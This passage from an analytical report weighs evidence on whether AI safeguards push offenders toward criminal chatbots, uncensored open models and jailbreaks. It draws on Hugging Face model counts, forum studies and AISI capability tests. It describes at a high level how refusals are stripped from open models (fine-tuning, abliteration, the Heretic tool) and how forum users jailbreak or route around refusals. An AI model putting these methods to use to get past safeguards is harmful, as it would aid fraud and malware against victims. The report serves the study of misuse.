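| WormGPT, 2023 | 84 payments in eight weeks | Public cryptocurrency records |
| WormGPT 4 | 571 subscribers to its Telegram channel | Telegram |
| KawaiiGPT | More than 500 registered users | Its developer |
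| DIG AI | About 10,000 requests on its first day | Its operator |
| Kriminal | More than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages | The seller's website |
| Leaked WormGPT | More than 4,000 accounts, about 200 of them paying | Study of the leak |
| Breached WormGPT | About 19,000 users | Data exposed in the breach |

Sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, but even their own figures are modest. Kriminal's figures work out to about eight messages per user, which looks more like curiosity than regular work. A Telegram channel's subscribers can also include journalists, researchers and police officers.

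About 5% of the leaked WormGPT's registered users had paid. It is the only service for which registered and paying users can be compared. If the same share of the 19,000 people in the breach had paid, about 950 would have been customers. This is a guess from a single case, but it is of the same order as an estimate by the security company Group-IB, also reported by Vedomosti. In January 2026, Group-IB counted at least three sellers with more than 1,000 customers between them.

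Payments to the 2023 WormGPT totaled $28,325, which Lin and colleagues present as a sign of how profitable the business is. This does not show that anyone used the product. The researchers paid and received nothing. Payments continued until 12 September, although Rapid7 dates the closure of the original service to August. Some of the money may have gone to an impostor, or to a seller who no longer had anything to sell. The 57 payments in one of the two currencies averaged only $27, far below the advertised monthly price.

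These small numbers suggest that few of the people refused by mainstream models turn to criminal chatbots. Rapid7 reports that at the cheap end of the market, free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services are often still the default. However, the figures don't cover private sales or services that nobody has investigated, and a few capable customers could do more harm than thousands of curious ones.

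Lin and colleagues also looked for signs of victims by comparing the phishing material from their tests with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing websites reported since November 2022. They found no close match. But the comparison could only have detected use by criminals who had made very similar requests, and 71 emails is a tiny sample, so it doesn't establish how much harm the services have done.

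## Counts of uncensored open models

If a chatbot refuses a request, a user who doesn't trust the sellers of criminal chatbots can download an uncensored model and run it himself. Nobody can directly count the people who do this, so researchers have counted the models instead, mostly on Hugging Face, and found thousands. The supply of uncensored models can grow for reasons unrelated to refusals, so growth in these totals is not a reliable measure of displacement.

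### How an open model loses its refusals

A model's tendency to refuse comes from its parameters, so anyone who can change the parameters can weaken that tendency. One way is fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples. To remove refusals, people use harmful answers, or ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safeguards from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200.

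Merging combines the parameters of several models into one, which may get its reasoning ability from one of them and its tendency to answer from another.

Abliteration edits a model's parameters without further training. It builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and his colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether the model refuses a request (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Suppressing that part leaves a model that seldom refuses. Abliteration used to require an expert, but a tool called Heretic can now do it automatically in a few minutes, according to an NPR report carried by WXXI News.

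Lin, who also led the Malla study, compared the results of these methods in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. The researchers sent 55 harmful requests to each of 12 uncensored models made by each method, and to each model they came from. They also tested compressed models, which store each parameter less precisely to fit on a smaller computer.

| Method | Requests answered by the uncensored model | Requests answered by the model it came from |
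|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78% | 21% |
| Abliteration | 68% | 13% |
| Merging | 66% | 62% |
| Compression | 68% | 72% |

Merging and compression made little difference because the starting models already answered most requests. The percentages also overstate how often the models answered, since any reply without one of 227 stock refusal phrases counted as an answer, even if it was evasive.

OpenAI disabled three of the services in the Malla study by retiring two old models, but nobody can recall an uncensored model once people have copied it. Hugging Face can delete its own copy, but anyone who already has the file can upload it somewhere else. Lin's team found 3,826 of the uncensored models, a third of the total, on five other hosting sites as well. Even if every copy were deleted, someone with the original open model could alter it again.

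A developer can still limit what an altered model knows by filtering its training data. Early research mentioned by WXXI News suggests that leaving out material about biological weapons reduces how often a model gives harmful information about them. Filtering would do little against fraud, because a model that can write an ordinary business email can also write a phishing email.

### Four counts

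The main counts of uncensored models differ in what they include.

| Source | Date of count | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | July 2025 | 11,598 | Text models that appear uncensored from their origins and descriptions |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models with words such as "uncensored" or "roleplay" in their name, tags or description |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Abliterated models |
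| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" |

The number of uncensored models in the table falls by 44% in a year, almost certainly because the definitions differ between counts. Only changes within a single count are evidence of growth.

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for about 17 words and word stems that people use to advertise missing safeguards. The search returned 8,608 folders, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than half a percent of everything on the site. The search misses uncensored models with uninformative descriptions, while the word "roleplay" brings in models made for games and fiction that may refuse requests as often as other models. Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases, which also raises the total.

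To check whether the models were uncensored, Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unmodified models. Nearly all the requests were made without a jailbreak attempt. The modified models complied with 80.0% of requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. For harmful instructions, a category that includes phishing, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, and its compliance ratings matched Sokhansanj's in 99.7% of 300 cases.

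The gap is too large for grading errors to explain, but the 20 models were not a random sample. Sokhansanj picked the leading candidate from each family of models, favouring large and recent ones, so the 80% figure may not hold for the thousands of obscure models in the count. The test also counted partial compliance as compliance and did not measure whether an answer would have helped anyone commit a crime.

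Lin's team tried to find uncensored models that a keyword search misses by looking at what each model was built from. Uploaders often name the original model and the data they used, even when they do not mention safeguards. If someone fine-tuned an uncensored model on a collection of harmful text, the result is probably uncensored too. The team built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, linking each to those it came from. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as safeguarded, and some of the datasets in the same way. They then trained a program to infer the status of the rest from their descriptions and the models and datasets linked to them.

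On models with known labels, the program was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search. But those labels came from the models' descriptions, so the program may be less accurate on models whose descriptions don't indicate that they are uncensored, which are the ones it was built to find. A direct test gives some support to the program's classifications. A sample of 84 models that the program had classified as uncensored answered an average of 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 safeguarded models.

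The larger problem is that 8,647 of the 11,598, or 74.5%, are compressed copies of other models. Uploading one uncensored model in six sizes adds six entries to the count but gives a malicious user only one new model, although the smaller versions let more people run it. Without the compressed copies, 2,951 models remain, which is fairly close to the 3,471 original uncensored models in the separate 2026 count mentioned at the start.

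NPR does not explain the method behind its figures of about 600 and over 6,000. It credits the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, with the related finding that abliterated models now outnumber those uncensored by other methods. Abliteration was new in 2024, so almost any count of abliterated models would have started low. Some of the tenfold rise must reflect people switching from fine-tuning to abliteration, a switch that increases the number of abliterated models without increasing the number of uncensored ones.

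### Downloads

Downloads seem to be a closer measure of use than the number of models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of uncensored models, but had no data for about a tenth of the models. One ordinary Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads at the same time.

Neither figure measures how many people use these models. Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user, and someone who rents a new cloud server each day may download the same model every day. Downloads can also undercount users, because a scam compound needs to download a model only once to supply hundreds of workers, and an application built on one downloaded model can serve thousands of customers. Still, most of the models are small enough for private use. The most common size is about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a mid-range graphics card.

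Lin's team reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total, more than four times Sokhansanj's figure from two months later. Much of the difference comes from models that never had safeguards, which Lin's team counts as uncensored. The most downloaded, at about 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that Mistral AI released for other developers to build on, without safeguards. Seven general-purpose releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for about 40% of the study's downloads. The total does not separate downloads for ordinary uses, such as building a customer-service chatbot, from downloads for writing malware.

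In Sokhansanj's data, 20 accounts supplied 86% of downloads, and one supplied more than a fifth. Many of these accounts seem to belong to hobbyists who convert and upload other people's models in bulk. Their output can rise sharply when one person automates the work, even if demand hasn't changed.

### What people use the models for

Uploaders' labels give some idea of what they expect people to want. Lin's team sorted the models by advertised function, and a model could have more than one.

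| Advertised function | Models | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 44% |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 | 30% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 21% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 4% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3% |

Far more of the models are for sexual role-play than for hacking, although the largest category could include almost any use. The 413 models for offensive cybersecurity have lawful users too, since companies pay security testers to attack their systems. Some people may use the medical models because they are tired of chatbots that refuse harmless questions about the body.

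The researchers found a similar pattern in applications. Of 52 websites running on uncensored models, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. The role-play share is probably inflated, because two of the seven directories searched list only sexual chatbots. Among 229 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 14 met the researchers' definition of malicious, all for role-play or storytelling. Lin and his co-authors report "hundreds of malicious applications" in their abstract, but their results contain 57 across the two groups.

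Most of those 57 count as malicious only if sexual fiction does. Some of that fiction is plainly criminal. One role-play site with more than 14,000 active users had reportedly offered scenarios involving child sexual abuse, and has begun to remove them. People may well have moved there after a mainstream chatbot refused to produce such material, so a study of displacement should include role-play. But the total is very weak evidence about fraud or malware.

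The evidence from criminal forums is more relevant but much smaller. Lin's team searched three forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant posts. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for paid services such as WormGPT, and one shared a finished script. These posts show that offenders know about uncensored models and help one another use them. But readers of these guides were looking for an alternative to criminal chatbots, so they may have been avoiding the sellers' prices and frauds rather than a mainstream model's refusals.

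WXXI News describes an exchange that the security company Alice found on a cybercrime forum. Someone asked how to get around a model's restrictions so that he could use AI for scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Taking that advice would be an example of displacement, but WXXI News does not report whether he did.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported in January 2026 that they had spent 293 days watching servers that ran open models and whose owners had left them reachable from the internet. The researchers could read the system prompts on some of these servers, and they judged 7.5% of those prompts to be potentially harmful.

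That is a share of the servers with visible prompts, not of all servers. If prompts had been visible on a quarter of the servers, those known to have potentially harmful prompts would have made up about 1.9% of the total, and the hidden prompts could have been more or less harmful. The count would also miss careful criminals, who would not leave their servers open. A potentially harmful prompt does not prove that anyone used the server for a crime, or that its owner had ever tried a mainstream chatbot.

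Researchers can also measure demand with a decoy. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* describes how the European non-profit AI Forensics put a fake image editor on Hugging Face in 2026. The editor produced no images and only recorded requests. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% were sexual, although nothing about the tool advertised that use. Some people may have submitted several requests when no picture appeared, and image editors attract different users from chatbots. But a decoy text model could record the proportion of requests about fraud or malware, which can't be learned from download counts.

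### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to a November 2026 article by Stokel-Walker for the news site Transformer. It is less clear whether this covers a model that never refuses requests, since such a model will write malware but its maker may not have designed it to.

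Hugging Face has removed at least one such model. In early October 2026, it took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, that the uploader had marketed explicitly for offensive hacking. Another abliterated version by the same uploader stayed up, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up. It too was advertised as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claimed to have tested it on ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one and not the others.

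Lin's team reports that Hugging Face reviews models only after users complain, and its handling of image tools fits that description. After press investigations in 2025, it removed some tools for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, but Transformer found many others still available in June 2026 (*Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*). Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified earlier seemed to have kept their accounts.

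Opinions differ on whether removing uncensored models would achieve much. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine", and is working to keep his tool available if hosting sites turn against such models. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished models to everybody. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

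Woodward's distinction fits the seized booter sites, which lost most of their visitors even when they quickly returned. Twenty accounts supply most downloads of uncensored models, so Hugging Face could make these models noticeably harder to find by acting against a few people. Doing so would also inconvenience role-players and security researchers, and it probably would not stop a malware developer.

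### Why the counts might have risen

If safeguards were pushing large numbers of people towards uncensored models, the counts would rise. They would also rise if every safeguard had stayed exactly as it was, as long as there were more base models to alter or altering them became easier. Roughly,

new uncensored uploads = new base models × altered versions of each × uploads of each version.

New uploads could rise tenfold, as in NPR's figures, without any increase in refusals. This would happen if companies released twice as many base models, hobbyists used easier tools to make two and a half times as many altered versions of each, and they uploaded each version in twice as many sizes. These numbers are invented, but all three factors have probably grown. Heretic has made abliteration easier, and compressed copies already dominate Lin's count.

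The timing in Sokhansanj's data also suggests that new base models prompt uploads. Uploads seemed to jump after major releases, such as Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral AI's first models that autumn. Growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable base models appeared. The share of uploads based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 17% before March 2025 to 32% afterwards, which suggests that uploaders follow whichever open models are popular. Sokhansanj did not test these patterns statistically or compare them with the dates on which mainstream providers tightened their safeguards, so the data do not rule out tighter safeguards as a cause.

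Demand for uncensored models can also grow without displacement. Some people want a model that runs on their own machine to keep companies from reading their conversations, and they might choose an uncensored one because it is popular. Others want role-play or, like Weidmann, object on principle to a few companies deciding what a model may discuss. Samuel Hunter of NCITE says police may use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

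Some of this demand comes from refusals. A novelist who leaves ChatGPT because it will not write a violent scene has moved because of a safeguard, but was not committing a crime. Safeguards can therefore drive many people to uncensored models while displacing very little crime. They could also displace a lot of crime without visibly changing the total of 43 million downloads, if the people who moved were a few dozen capable offenders.

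### Data that could separate the causes

A useful first step would be to compare downloads of uncensored models with those of the ordinary models they came from. Both should rise if a base model becomes popular, but only the uncensored versions should rise if a mainstream provider tightens its safeguards.

Suppose people download the ordinary version of a model 1,000,000 times a week and its uncensored versions 50,000 times. A large AI company then introduces a stricter filter against hacking requests, and a month later the weekly figures are 1,200,000 and 66,000. Uncensored downloads have risen by 32%, but they would have reached 60,000 if they had grown only as fast as ordinary downloads, so only the other 6,000 could be an effect of the filter.

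Hugging Face publicly shows only downloads for the past month and for all time, so researchers would have to record the figures every day before the change or ask the company for its logs. They would also need to compare several filters introduced on different dates, because a new version of Heretic released in the same month as one filter could produce the same 6,000.

Comparing downloads of different kinds of uncensored model would help show whether growth comes from stricter filters or easier tools. A stricter hacking filter should increase downloads of models labelled for cybersecurity more than downloads of models labelled for role-play, whereas an easier abliteration tool should increase both. Many models have only a general label, so the comparison would miss some of the users who switch.

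Even if the number of cybersecurity models clearly rose, some of the increase would come from legitimate security testers, whom a stricter filter also refuses. To separate them from offenders, researchers need to know what individuals did before and after a refusal. The chat logs that Cisco Talos found on hackers' exposed machines would provide this information if they show a refused request, then the installation of an uncensored model, then the same request again. Police who seize an offender's computer could look for the same sequence and check whether he went on to commit the crime.

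## What offenders say and do on criminal forums

Researchers can also look for refused users on criminal forums, where offenders trade tools, ask for help and complain when something doesn't work. Researchers can learn more about motives from posts than from download counts, because some people describe what they wanted, what the model refused and what they tried next. But most forum users write very little, so the people who post in detail are a poor sample of offenders, and nobody checks their claims.

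### The CrimeBB study

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares with researchers. The posts span more than 15 years and come from forums and chat channels about hacking, stolen accounts, romance scams, search-engine spam and cheating in video games. Collier and Thomas also worked on the 2019 study of booters.

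The researchers searched for 13 words and phrases, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept a whole thread (a post with all its replies) if any part of it matched. This produced 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 remained after they dropped those that began before November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The dropped threads outnumbered the remaining ones by about seven to one, so words like "model" must have matched many threads that had nothing to do with chatbots. The 97,895 threads are therefore a pool to search in, not a count of discussions about AI.

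A program then sorted the threads by similarity of meaning into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. These never held more than 100 threads in a month. However, in a check against six forum sections devoted to AI, the program failed to place 43.7% of the threads there in any topic, so the topics are more useful for seeing when interest rose and fell than for measuring how much there was.

Most of the findings come from about 3,200 threads that two researchers read themselves. They drew 300 at random, spread over time and forums, and another 300 from across the topics. A language model picked the other 2,603, four-fifths of the sample, because they seemed to be about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it. The researchers warn that these threads alone would have been wholly misleading, because the random threads contained more common uses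 that the model had missed. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

Hughes and colleagues report themes without counts, so when they write that many users complained of something, the reader has to trust their judgement of how many. They also altered the posts they quote and left the forums unnamed to protect the posters, so outsiders can't easily check the originals.

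### Jailbreaks that stop working

Forum users had some early success in jailbreaking mainstream chatbots, but Hughes and colleagues found widespread frustration from late 2024 onwards. Jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for only "a week or a few days". Many users thought that DeepSeek refused less than the American models. Others had begun to share jailbreaks for open models that they ran on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because no company can update the model.

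In exchange for that permanence, they accepted offline models that the researchers describe as generally much worse, slower and demanding on hardware, a judgement that dates from 2025 or earlier. It is curious that these users wanted jailbreaks for open models when Hugging Face offered thousands of uncensored models that need none. Some may not have known about them, which would fit the earlier point that offenders are slow to take up unfamiliar tools.

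Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that safeguards add friction and keep beginners from misusing AI on a large scale. They were already critics of the AI industry, so they had no obvious motive to praise its products, and they remark that the conclusion may seem counter-intuitive for a paper like theirs.

However, the short lifespan applies to jailbreaks that people post publicly, where AI companies can also read them. Someone who finds a reliable one has good reason to keep it private, so private jailbreaks may last much longer. Complaints also show that safeguards slow people down, but not that those people did less harm.

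A second piece of evidence is a forum user's 2023 offer to make fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Hughes and colleagues argue that people pay for such a service only if they can't easily make the pictures themselves, and contrast it with early 2026, when any Grok user could. The service is also a small case of displacement, since its customers went to a specialist for pictures that mainstream tools would not make. The price and the trouble of finding a seller presumably put other people off, though there is no count of how many.

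### Criminal chatbots and ready-made scripts

Criminal chatbots drew a lot of interest on the forums. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations to show that the chatbot would discuss illegal subjects, though it mostly did so in very general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from these services or built working tools with them. They think much of the talk was social, a way for newcomers to take part in hacker culture.

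One developer who was closing his service told the forum that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could match it with a well-known jailbreak. The researchers removed the product's name and dated the post to the second quarter of 2024. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a 2023 survey of four forums, quotes almost the same words from the announcement that closed WormGPT in August 2023. The later post may be a copy, or its date may be wrong. Either way, the two studies partly rely on the same man's statement, so they support each other less than they seem to.

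Talk of criminal chatbots declined from early 2024, and discussions of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. People who reported success had also used mainstream products. One user had tried ten scripts for sorting his email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these reports were about legitimate jobs or hobbies, and even the criminal projects mainly needed ordinary programming help, which there is no reason for a chatbot to refuse.

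Experienced users got more out of the models than beginners. "You need to have a basic level of how code works", one wrote, because otherwise you can't tell which part has broken. When another user explained how he had used DeepSeek to hide malware from antivirus software, someone joked that a threat analyst facing such work could go home after an hour. Beginners mostly used scripts that other people had written. Sellers charge for these scripts while they work well and often give them away once they become less effective.

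A beginner who downloads an old script after ChatGPT refuses to give him malware may still do some of the damage he intended. A study that tracked only AI tools would count him as stopped.

AI had become popular with people running cheap, large-scale schemes. They filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, sold generated e-books, ran social media bots and wrote messages to the targets of romance scams. Few of the requests they make to AI models look harmful by themselves, so safeguards rarely block them. As a result, safeguards neither prevent this misuse nor push it elsewhere.

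### Why mentions can rise without much success

The security firm KELA counted mentions instead of reading threads for evidence of success. According to Infosecurity Magazine, KELA found that discussions of jailbreaks rose by 52% in 2024 and mentions of malicious AI tools and tactics by 219%. The article gives no starting numbers, so the 219% rise could be from 100 mentions to 319 or from 100,000 to 319,000.

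Criminal forums probably had little discussion of AI at first. In 2023, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the four forums it examined, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched 373,024 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 in nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on Tor. Mentions of AI rose roughly 20-fold, from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT to 29.1 a month afterwards, though these figures are not adjusted for growth in the forum itself. AI appeared in only 0.30% of the posts and comments.

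| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments mentioning AI | Share of their content |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Fraud techniques | 286 | 0.17% |
| Stolen card data | 96 | 0.09% |
| False identity documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

The names of five criminal chatbots matched 109 times, compared with 968 matches for general terms such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM". This is consistent with the preference for mainstream products on the CrimeBB forums, although a mention of ChatGPT may be a complaint or a link to a news story. The last two rows together contain eight mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues offer three explanations: AI may be of little use for that work, it may not have been adopted yet, or the people doing the work may not discuss it on a public forum. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

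A well-known name can also attract discussion for years without a working product behind it. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025. According to Help Net Security, WormGPT made up 26% of the product mentions, FraudGPT 18% and DarkGPT 16%. By then the original WormGPT and DarkGPT had stopped working, and FraudGPT may never have worked, though other sellers have since reused at least two of the names.

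Dupont and colleagues use a theory from the sociologist Everett Rogers that helps explain the gap. Rogers divided the adoption of anything new into five stages. People hear about it, form an opinion, decide whether to adopt it, use it, and then confirm or reverse that decision. Most forum talk belongs to the first two stages. A surge in mentions shows that many people have reached those stages, but some of them will go no further.

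Better safeguards can increase the amount of talk about jailbreaks. If a forum's members started a new thread whenever their jailbreak stopped working, they would start two threads a year if each jailbreak lasted six months and 52 if each lasted a week. Jailbreak threads would be 26 times as common, even though members would spend more of the year without a working jailbreak.

Forum discussion of a method can also decline because the method works. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of automated article-writing peaked early and then declined, and they suggest that people stopped asking because the methods had begun to work. But they link the decline in talk of criminal chatbots to disappointment. Both explanations may be correct, since they rest on what people wrote as well as how often they wrote, but the number of posts alone could not have distinguished them.

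KELA's 219% rise appears to conflict with the decline that Hughes and colleagues saw in the same year. The two teams probably read different forums, and KELA's category of "tools and tactics" is broader than criminal chatbots. Annual totals can also hide a decline. If mentions shot up at the end of 2023 and then fell slowly, the 2024 total would still be far above the 2023 total.

### Four reactions to a refusal

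Forum posts show that when a mainstream model refuses a request, users persist with it, switch to another model, return to older methods, or give up. Persistence is by far the best documented, because people who persist ask for help in public. Sophos describes a user who could not get ChatGPT to write malware and planned to work up to it in small steps, starting with a harmless script. The administrator of XSS, a Russian-language forum, installed a ChatGPT-based chatbot that refused to write malware for members. One member tried to jailbreak it and failed.

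Others keep trying after a ban. Hughes and colleagues found a lively trade in chatbot accounts and requests for help in evading bans. Sophos' 2026 survey, *AI in the underground*, describes sellers offering brokered access keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. However, people who buy these keys may never have had a request refused. Sophos presents the trade as a cheap way for people with little money to get access, and many of the account buyers in the CrimeBB study wanted to get around usage limits.

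The evidence that offenders move to other models is thinner. Forum users compared providers, discussed offline models, asked for access to criminal chatbots and, as the previous section describes, posted about building private substitutes. But the studies don't show anyone going through the whole sequence of reporting a refusal, switching models and returning to describe the result. Motives are also mixed. In 2026, Sophos saw a forum member recommend a free security-testing tool that runs on a local model and needs no cloud service, access key or subscription. Its appeal might be privacy or price.

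Some people moved, or thought of moving, because of monitoring. In Sophos' 2023 survey, one user wondered whether the police could see what people typed into ChatGPT, and who would be caught that way first. He expected offenders to develop small models for offline use. Monitoring is a safeguard too, so anyone who switched to an offline model to avoid it would count as displaced even if no model had ever refused them, and a study that looked only for refusals would miss them.

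Many forum users turn to older methods, but it is hard to tell whether safeguards are the reason. Ready-made scripts dominate the market, and most of their users never stopped using them. A user of Hackforums, a site popular with beginners, pointed out that people could search Google instead of asking ChatGPT. Someone on the same forum shared a program that detected ChatGPT's standard refusal wording, ran a Google search and gave ChatGPT the results to work from, repeating this up to five times. Sophos did not test the program but suspected that most people would lose patience and just use Google.

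Offenders also abandon AI for reasons unrelated to safeguards. One forum user advised against AI coding tools because his own skills had deteriorated. In the market for paid sexual chat, which overlaps with romance scams, users complained that automated messages had made customers suspicious, and some recommended going back to real conversation and charging more. A researcher who didn't ask these people why they stopped could mistake any of them for someone who quit because of a safeguard.

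Giving up is the hardest outcome to detect from forum posts, because people who lose interest have no reason to announce it. On Dread, 91% of the accounts were active in no more than two of the six subjects in the table, and the typical account in that group made its first and last posts less than a day apart. Someone who asks for a jailbreak, gets no useful answer and never posts again therefore looks like most other members of the forum. That person may have given up, found a jailbreak elsewhere or opened a new account.

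Sophos found that beginners often could not get past a refusal or, when they did, could not understand the errors in the code. Some of them must have given up. To learn how many, researchers would have to ask them, as Bennett and Wright did with burglars. Hughes and colleagues recommend interviewing forum members, which could at least reach people who failed but stayed in the community.

### Who is missing from the forums

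Forum studies miss many of the people whom safeguards stop most easily and many whom safeguards hardly affect. The people most likely to give up after one refusal, such as a curious teenager or someone angry with a former partner, may never visit a criminal forum, and the most capable offenders have little need of one.

CrimeBB's forums are open to anyone. Dupont and colleagues studied a wider range, from beginners' sites to Exploit, XSS and RAMP, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They too found doubts about whether AI worked well and was safe to use. But they kept only 163 of the 12,707 threads their search returned, and the 1,661 participants wrote an average of 1.4 messages each, which is too few to follow anyone's progress.

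Sophos noticed in 2023 that members of Exploit and XSS mostly discussed what AI might do one day, while members of the two less advanced forums shared code they had already generated. It is at least as likely that professionals were more careful about what they published as that beginners were ahead of them.

Organised groups and state hackers are mostly outside these samples. Hughes and colleagues saw almost no practical discussion of using faked voices or video against companies, and suggest that more professional operations do this work. A scam compound can train its workers in person, and a state hacking unit has good reason not to ask for help on Hackforums. For these offenders, providers' investigations and the logs that Cisco Talos collected are better evidence than forum posts, despite their own biases.

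The data are also getting old. The CrimeBB threads end in December 2025 and the Dread posts in January 2026. Sophos' 2026 survey runs to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled human researchers. Some forum members did not believe this claim, but they had no access to the model, which Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Their disbelief is therefore not evidence of how offenders would use such systems. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that an important innovation could spread in 2026.

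### The dispute with security firms

KELA's AI product research lead, Yael Kishon, told Infosecurity Magazine that the world was witnessing a "seismic shift" and that criminals were building whole sections of the underground economy around AI. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. The University of Edinburgh was blunter, titling its summary of a paper *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, though the paper itself found successful uses in spam, bots and some romance scams.

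The academics first object that the firms profit from alarm. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's business school that claimed 80% of ransomware attacks used AI. Experienced security professionals quickly debunked it. KELA's counts may be accurate despite its commercial interest, but that interest is a reason to doubt the inference that more talk means more dangerous criminals, which the counts alone can't support. KELA also reported that criminals were selling each other fake AI tools. The company took this as a sign of strong demand, but the fakes are equally a reason to think that many buyers had no working tool.

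Sophos says in its 2026 survey that people with working methods keep quiet, and firms that investigate break-ins sometimes see activity that never reaches a forum. Hughes and colleagues accept that some offenders may have found real uses for AI in private, but they argue that people on criminal forums have always turned useful methods into products. If AI had given many offenders a large advantage, they argue, somebody would by now be selling it to the rest, with guides and customer support. They found no such market for using AI to run botnets, booters or money laundering.

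This argument is good for methods that spread widely but weak for a small group that earns more by keeping its method secret. It also makes a testable prediction. In 2026, Sophos found voice bots for telephone fraud, several tools advertised as AI-powered, and a growing number of offers to hire specialists who could use AI for other criminals. That looks like the beginning of the market that was missing from the CrimeBB data. Sophos did not check whether any of the products worked, and notes that some sellers had labeled established tools "AI". It also reports that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to their toolkits for deceiving people.

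The two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. Sophos, a security firm, has been sceptical since 2023, while Dupont and his colleagues got their data from another security firm, Flare Systems, where one of them works. For beginners on open forums up to the end of 2025, the sceptics have the better evidence, because they read users' own accounts of trying the tools. Forum posts can't show which side is right about skilled groups in 2026.

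Hughes and colleagues propose tracking what sellers charge for getting around safeguards, a measure that depends less on what offenders choose to say. If the price of a forbidden picture rose from $1 to $5 after image tools became stricter, the new safeguards would probably have made such pictures harder to produce, and fewer people would be likely to buy one. A falling price would be harder to interpret, because mainstream safeguards might have weakened or open models might have become good enough for sellers to do without mainstream tools.

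## How much a user loses by moving

A user who moves to a weaker model after being refused will often do less harm with it. The formula for harm prevented includes this relative harm as *h*. Nobody has measured *h* directly, but several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

### How far behind open models are

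The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. To calculate a lag, the researchers looked for a leading closed model with similar scores and counted the months between the two release dates.

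The first test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those that usually need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the second test, a model had to attack a simulated company network by itself, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

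AISI therefore estimates that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is probably more than seven months. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

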